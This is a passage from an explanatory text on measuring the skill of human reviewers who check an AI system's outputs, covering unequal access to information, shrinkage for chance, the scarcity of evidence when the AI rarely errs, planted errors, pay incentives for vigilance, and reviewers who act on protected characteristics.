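Randomising cases does not correct for reviewers' unequal access to information. In the linear example, a reviewer who could learn the private information U by telephone, but whose judgment contained noise of variance 3, had a C of 0.139. A colleague without a telephone would have a C of 0, however well she read the file. If she could make the same calls and her noise had a variance of only 0.25, her C would be 0.354. Ranking the two by C while only one has a telephone would put the less skilled reviewer first, and a company that acted on that ranking might dismiss the better one.

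The hit and false-alarm rates have the same weakness, because better access raises d′ just as skill does. If reviewers' access differs for good reasons, the analyst should compare reviewers only with others who have the same tools and permissions. If the company already allows calls in a random half of cases to measure what they add, it can also compare reviewers within each half to see how well each one judges from the file alone and what each gets out of a phone call.

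### Correcting for chance

Even with random cases and equal access, the reviewer at the top of the table will usually have had some luck. Suppose a company measures each reviewer's hit rate in percentage points above or below the team's average. The true differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects true differences:

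reliability = 2² / (2² + 4²) = 4/20 = 0.2

The best estimate of a reviewer's true difference is her measured difference multiplied by the reliability, an adjustment called shrinkage. With a reliability of 0.2, a reviewer who measured +6 is probably about +1.2. If the differences are normally distributed, she still has about a one in four chance of being below average.

Large measured gaps between reviewers can arise by chance. If 20 equally good reviewers were each measured with a standard error of 4 points, the top scorer would on average appear 7.5 points above the mean.

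The company can estimate the true standard deviation by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the reviewers' results and taking the square root. Here the results would have a variance of about 20, and subtracting 16 leaves 4, which gives a standard deviation of about 2. With few reviewers, this estimate is rough and the subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, in which case the data show no differences worth rewarding.

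If all reviewers have the same standard error, shrinkage narrows the gaps between them but keeps their order. If their caseloads differ, it can reverse the order. A reviewer with four times as many cases as the colleague whose +6 became +1.2 has a standard error of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, so a measured +4 becomes +2 and now ranks higher. Without this correction, the top and bottom of a ranking fill up with people who have handled few cases. A reliability of 0.8 requires a standard error of 1, which takes 16 times as many cases as a standard error of 4.

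### When the AI system is rarely wrong

Many overseers exist mainly to catch the AI system's errors, and the better the system, the less evidence there is about who catches them. Suppose a reviewer catches about 60% of errors, and the company wants to know this rate to within a standard error of 0.1. The number of errors required is

n = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 24

If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, an overseer has to review 2,400 cases to see 24 errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, she has to review 24,000, or about half a year's work at 200 cases a day. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors she catches would run from roughly 40% to 80%. Showing that an overseer who catches 70% of errors is better than one who catches 60% would take about 350 errors each, or 350,000 cases each at the 0.1% error rate.

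Planting errors avoids this problem. The company adds wrong outputs to the queue for cases whose right answer it already knows, and counts how many each reviewer catches. If 1% of the queue is planted, a reviewer sees 24 planted errors in 2,400 cases, however reliable the system is. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to make planted errors. The company can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the system's own. Or it can reuse real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look natural. Yin and colleagues argue that a reviewer should then be unable to recognise a planted case without doing the checking it is meant to test.

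Reusing corrected mistakes to measure an overseer's catch rate will probably give too high a figure, because the collection contains only errors that somebody noticed. Planting errors may also change how people work, since someone who expects one output in a hundred to be wrong may look harder than someone who expects one in a thousand.

A high catch rate on planted errors means little without the false-alarm rate on ordinary cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The company must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted output that a reviewer misses.

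Planted errors mostly test vigilance, meaning whether the reviewer is really checking. They seldom test private information, because the error must be detectable from the contents of the planted case. For example, when a company replays last year's payment with a falsely low score, there is no customer to call. A reviewer who is good at hearing hesitation on the phone can't use that skill, so she can rank below a colleague who reads files carefully and never calls anyone. An actor could play the customer, at some expense, but the reviewer would be hearing the actor's hesitation instead of a real customer's.

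### Paying people to watch a reliable system

A low catch rate may also mean that checking isn't worth the reviewer's effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI system becomes more reliable. According to Wharton's summary of their argument, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might delay a better system, use it without any review and accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

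Yin and colleagues treat this as a special case of a more general result. In their model the AI system errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is therefore right with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose a reviewer's catch rate equals her effort, e, and that this effort costs her e²/2 pounds per payment reviewed, so a catch rate of 0.6 costs her £0.18. If the company pays her R pounds for each correct output and the system errs with probability p, each small increase in effort earns her R × p per unit and costs her e per unit, so she will choose e = R × p. To get a catch rate of 0.6, the company must pay £60 per correct output when the system errs 1% of the time and £600 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Nearly all of this money goes on outputs that would have been correct without her review.

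Yin and colleagues prove that even under more elaborate rules based on accuracy, the payment grows without limit as errors become rarer, though perhaps only with the logarithm of 1/p. The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. In the example at 0.1%, a £600 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive and cost the reviewer an average of only £0.24 per payment, but few people would accept such a job.

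Rewarding planted errors avoids the expense. If 5% of outputs are planted errors and the company pays £12 for each one caught, extra effort earns her 0.05 × £12 = 60p per unit, and she again chooses an effort of 0.6. The bonus averages 36p per payment, however reliable the system is, and the company must also cover the cost of making the planted cases. In this model, effort never makes anyone reject a correct output, but in a real queue the bonus would also reward people for rejecting every output, so the company would have to charge for false alarms too.

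All this is theory and assumes that people respond only to money, but there is some experimental evidence for the underlying behaviour. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts put in less effort when the AI prediction was confident. Its best policy let the AI system decide those cases alone and left the others to people. Wharton likewise recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

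Reviewers of a very reliable system may catch fewer of its errors because they have less reason to check. Ranking them against reviewers of a less reliable system would make a difference in incentives look like a difference in skill.

### Information an overseer may not use

An overseer may notice things that predict the outcome but that she has no right to act on. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 customers with identical recorded inputs speak with a particular accent, and 14% of their payments are fraudulent, compared with 9% of the rest. A reviewer who marks everyone with the accent has a C of about 0.07, so her residual shows that she contributes something beyond the file. But she has sorted customers by their probable origin, and 172 of the 200 people she marked are honest. In many countries this could be unlawful discrimination, and most people would think it unfair even where it is legal.

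The method of Hoffman and colleagues would not catch such a reviewer either. Their model allows for managers who favour certain demographic groups, but assumes that these preferences are unrelated to worker quality, so bias shows up as worse hires. But a manager who turns away women he believes to be pregnant, because he expects them to leave sooner, might well hire people who stay longer. His exceptions would look like good private information, although US law forbids such discrimination.

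An analyst can look for this by adding the protected characteristic to the baseline, for the audit only. In the example with the accent, C falls from 0.07 to 0. If a reviewer's C falls only from 0.28 to 0.25, most of her contribution has another source. However, the company may not have the characteristic on file, and privacy law may limit its right to collect it. A rough substitute, such as a guess based on surnames, will leave some of the effect in the residual. As a second check, the analyst can compare false-alarm rates between groups of honest customers, which measures the harm directly and doesn't depend on why the reviewer marked them.

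The company should make this correction before it ranks reviewers. Otherwise a reviewer who acts on a customer's accent will score higher than an equally skilled colleague who ignores it.
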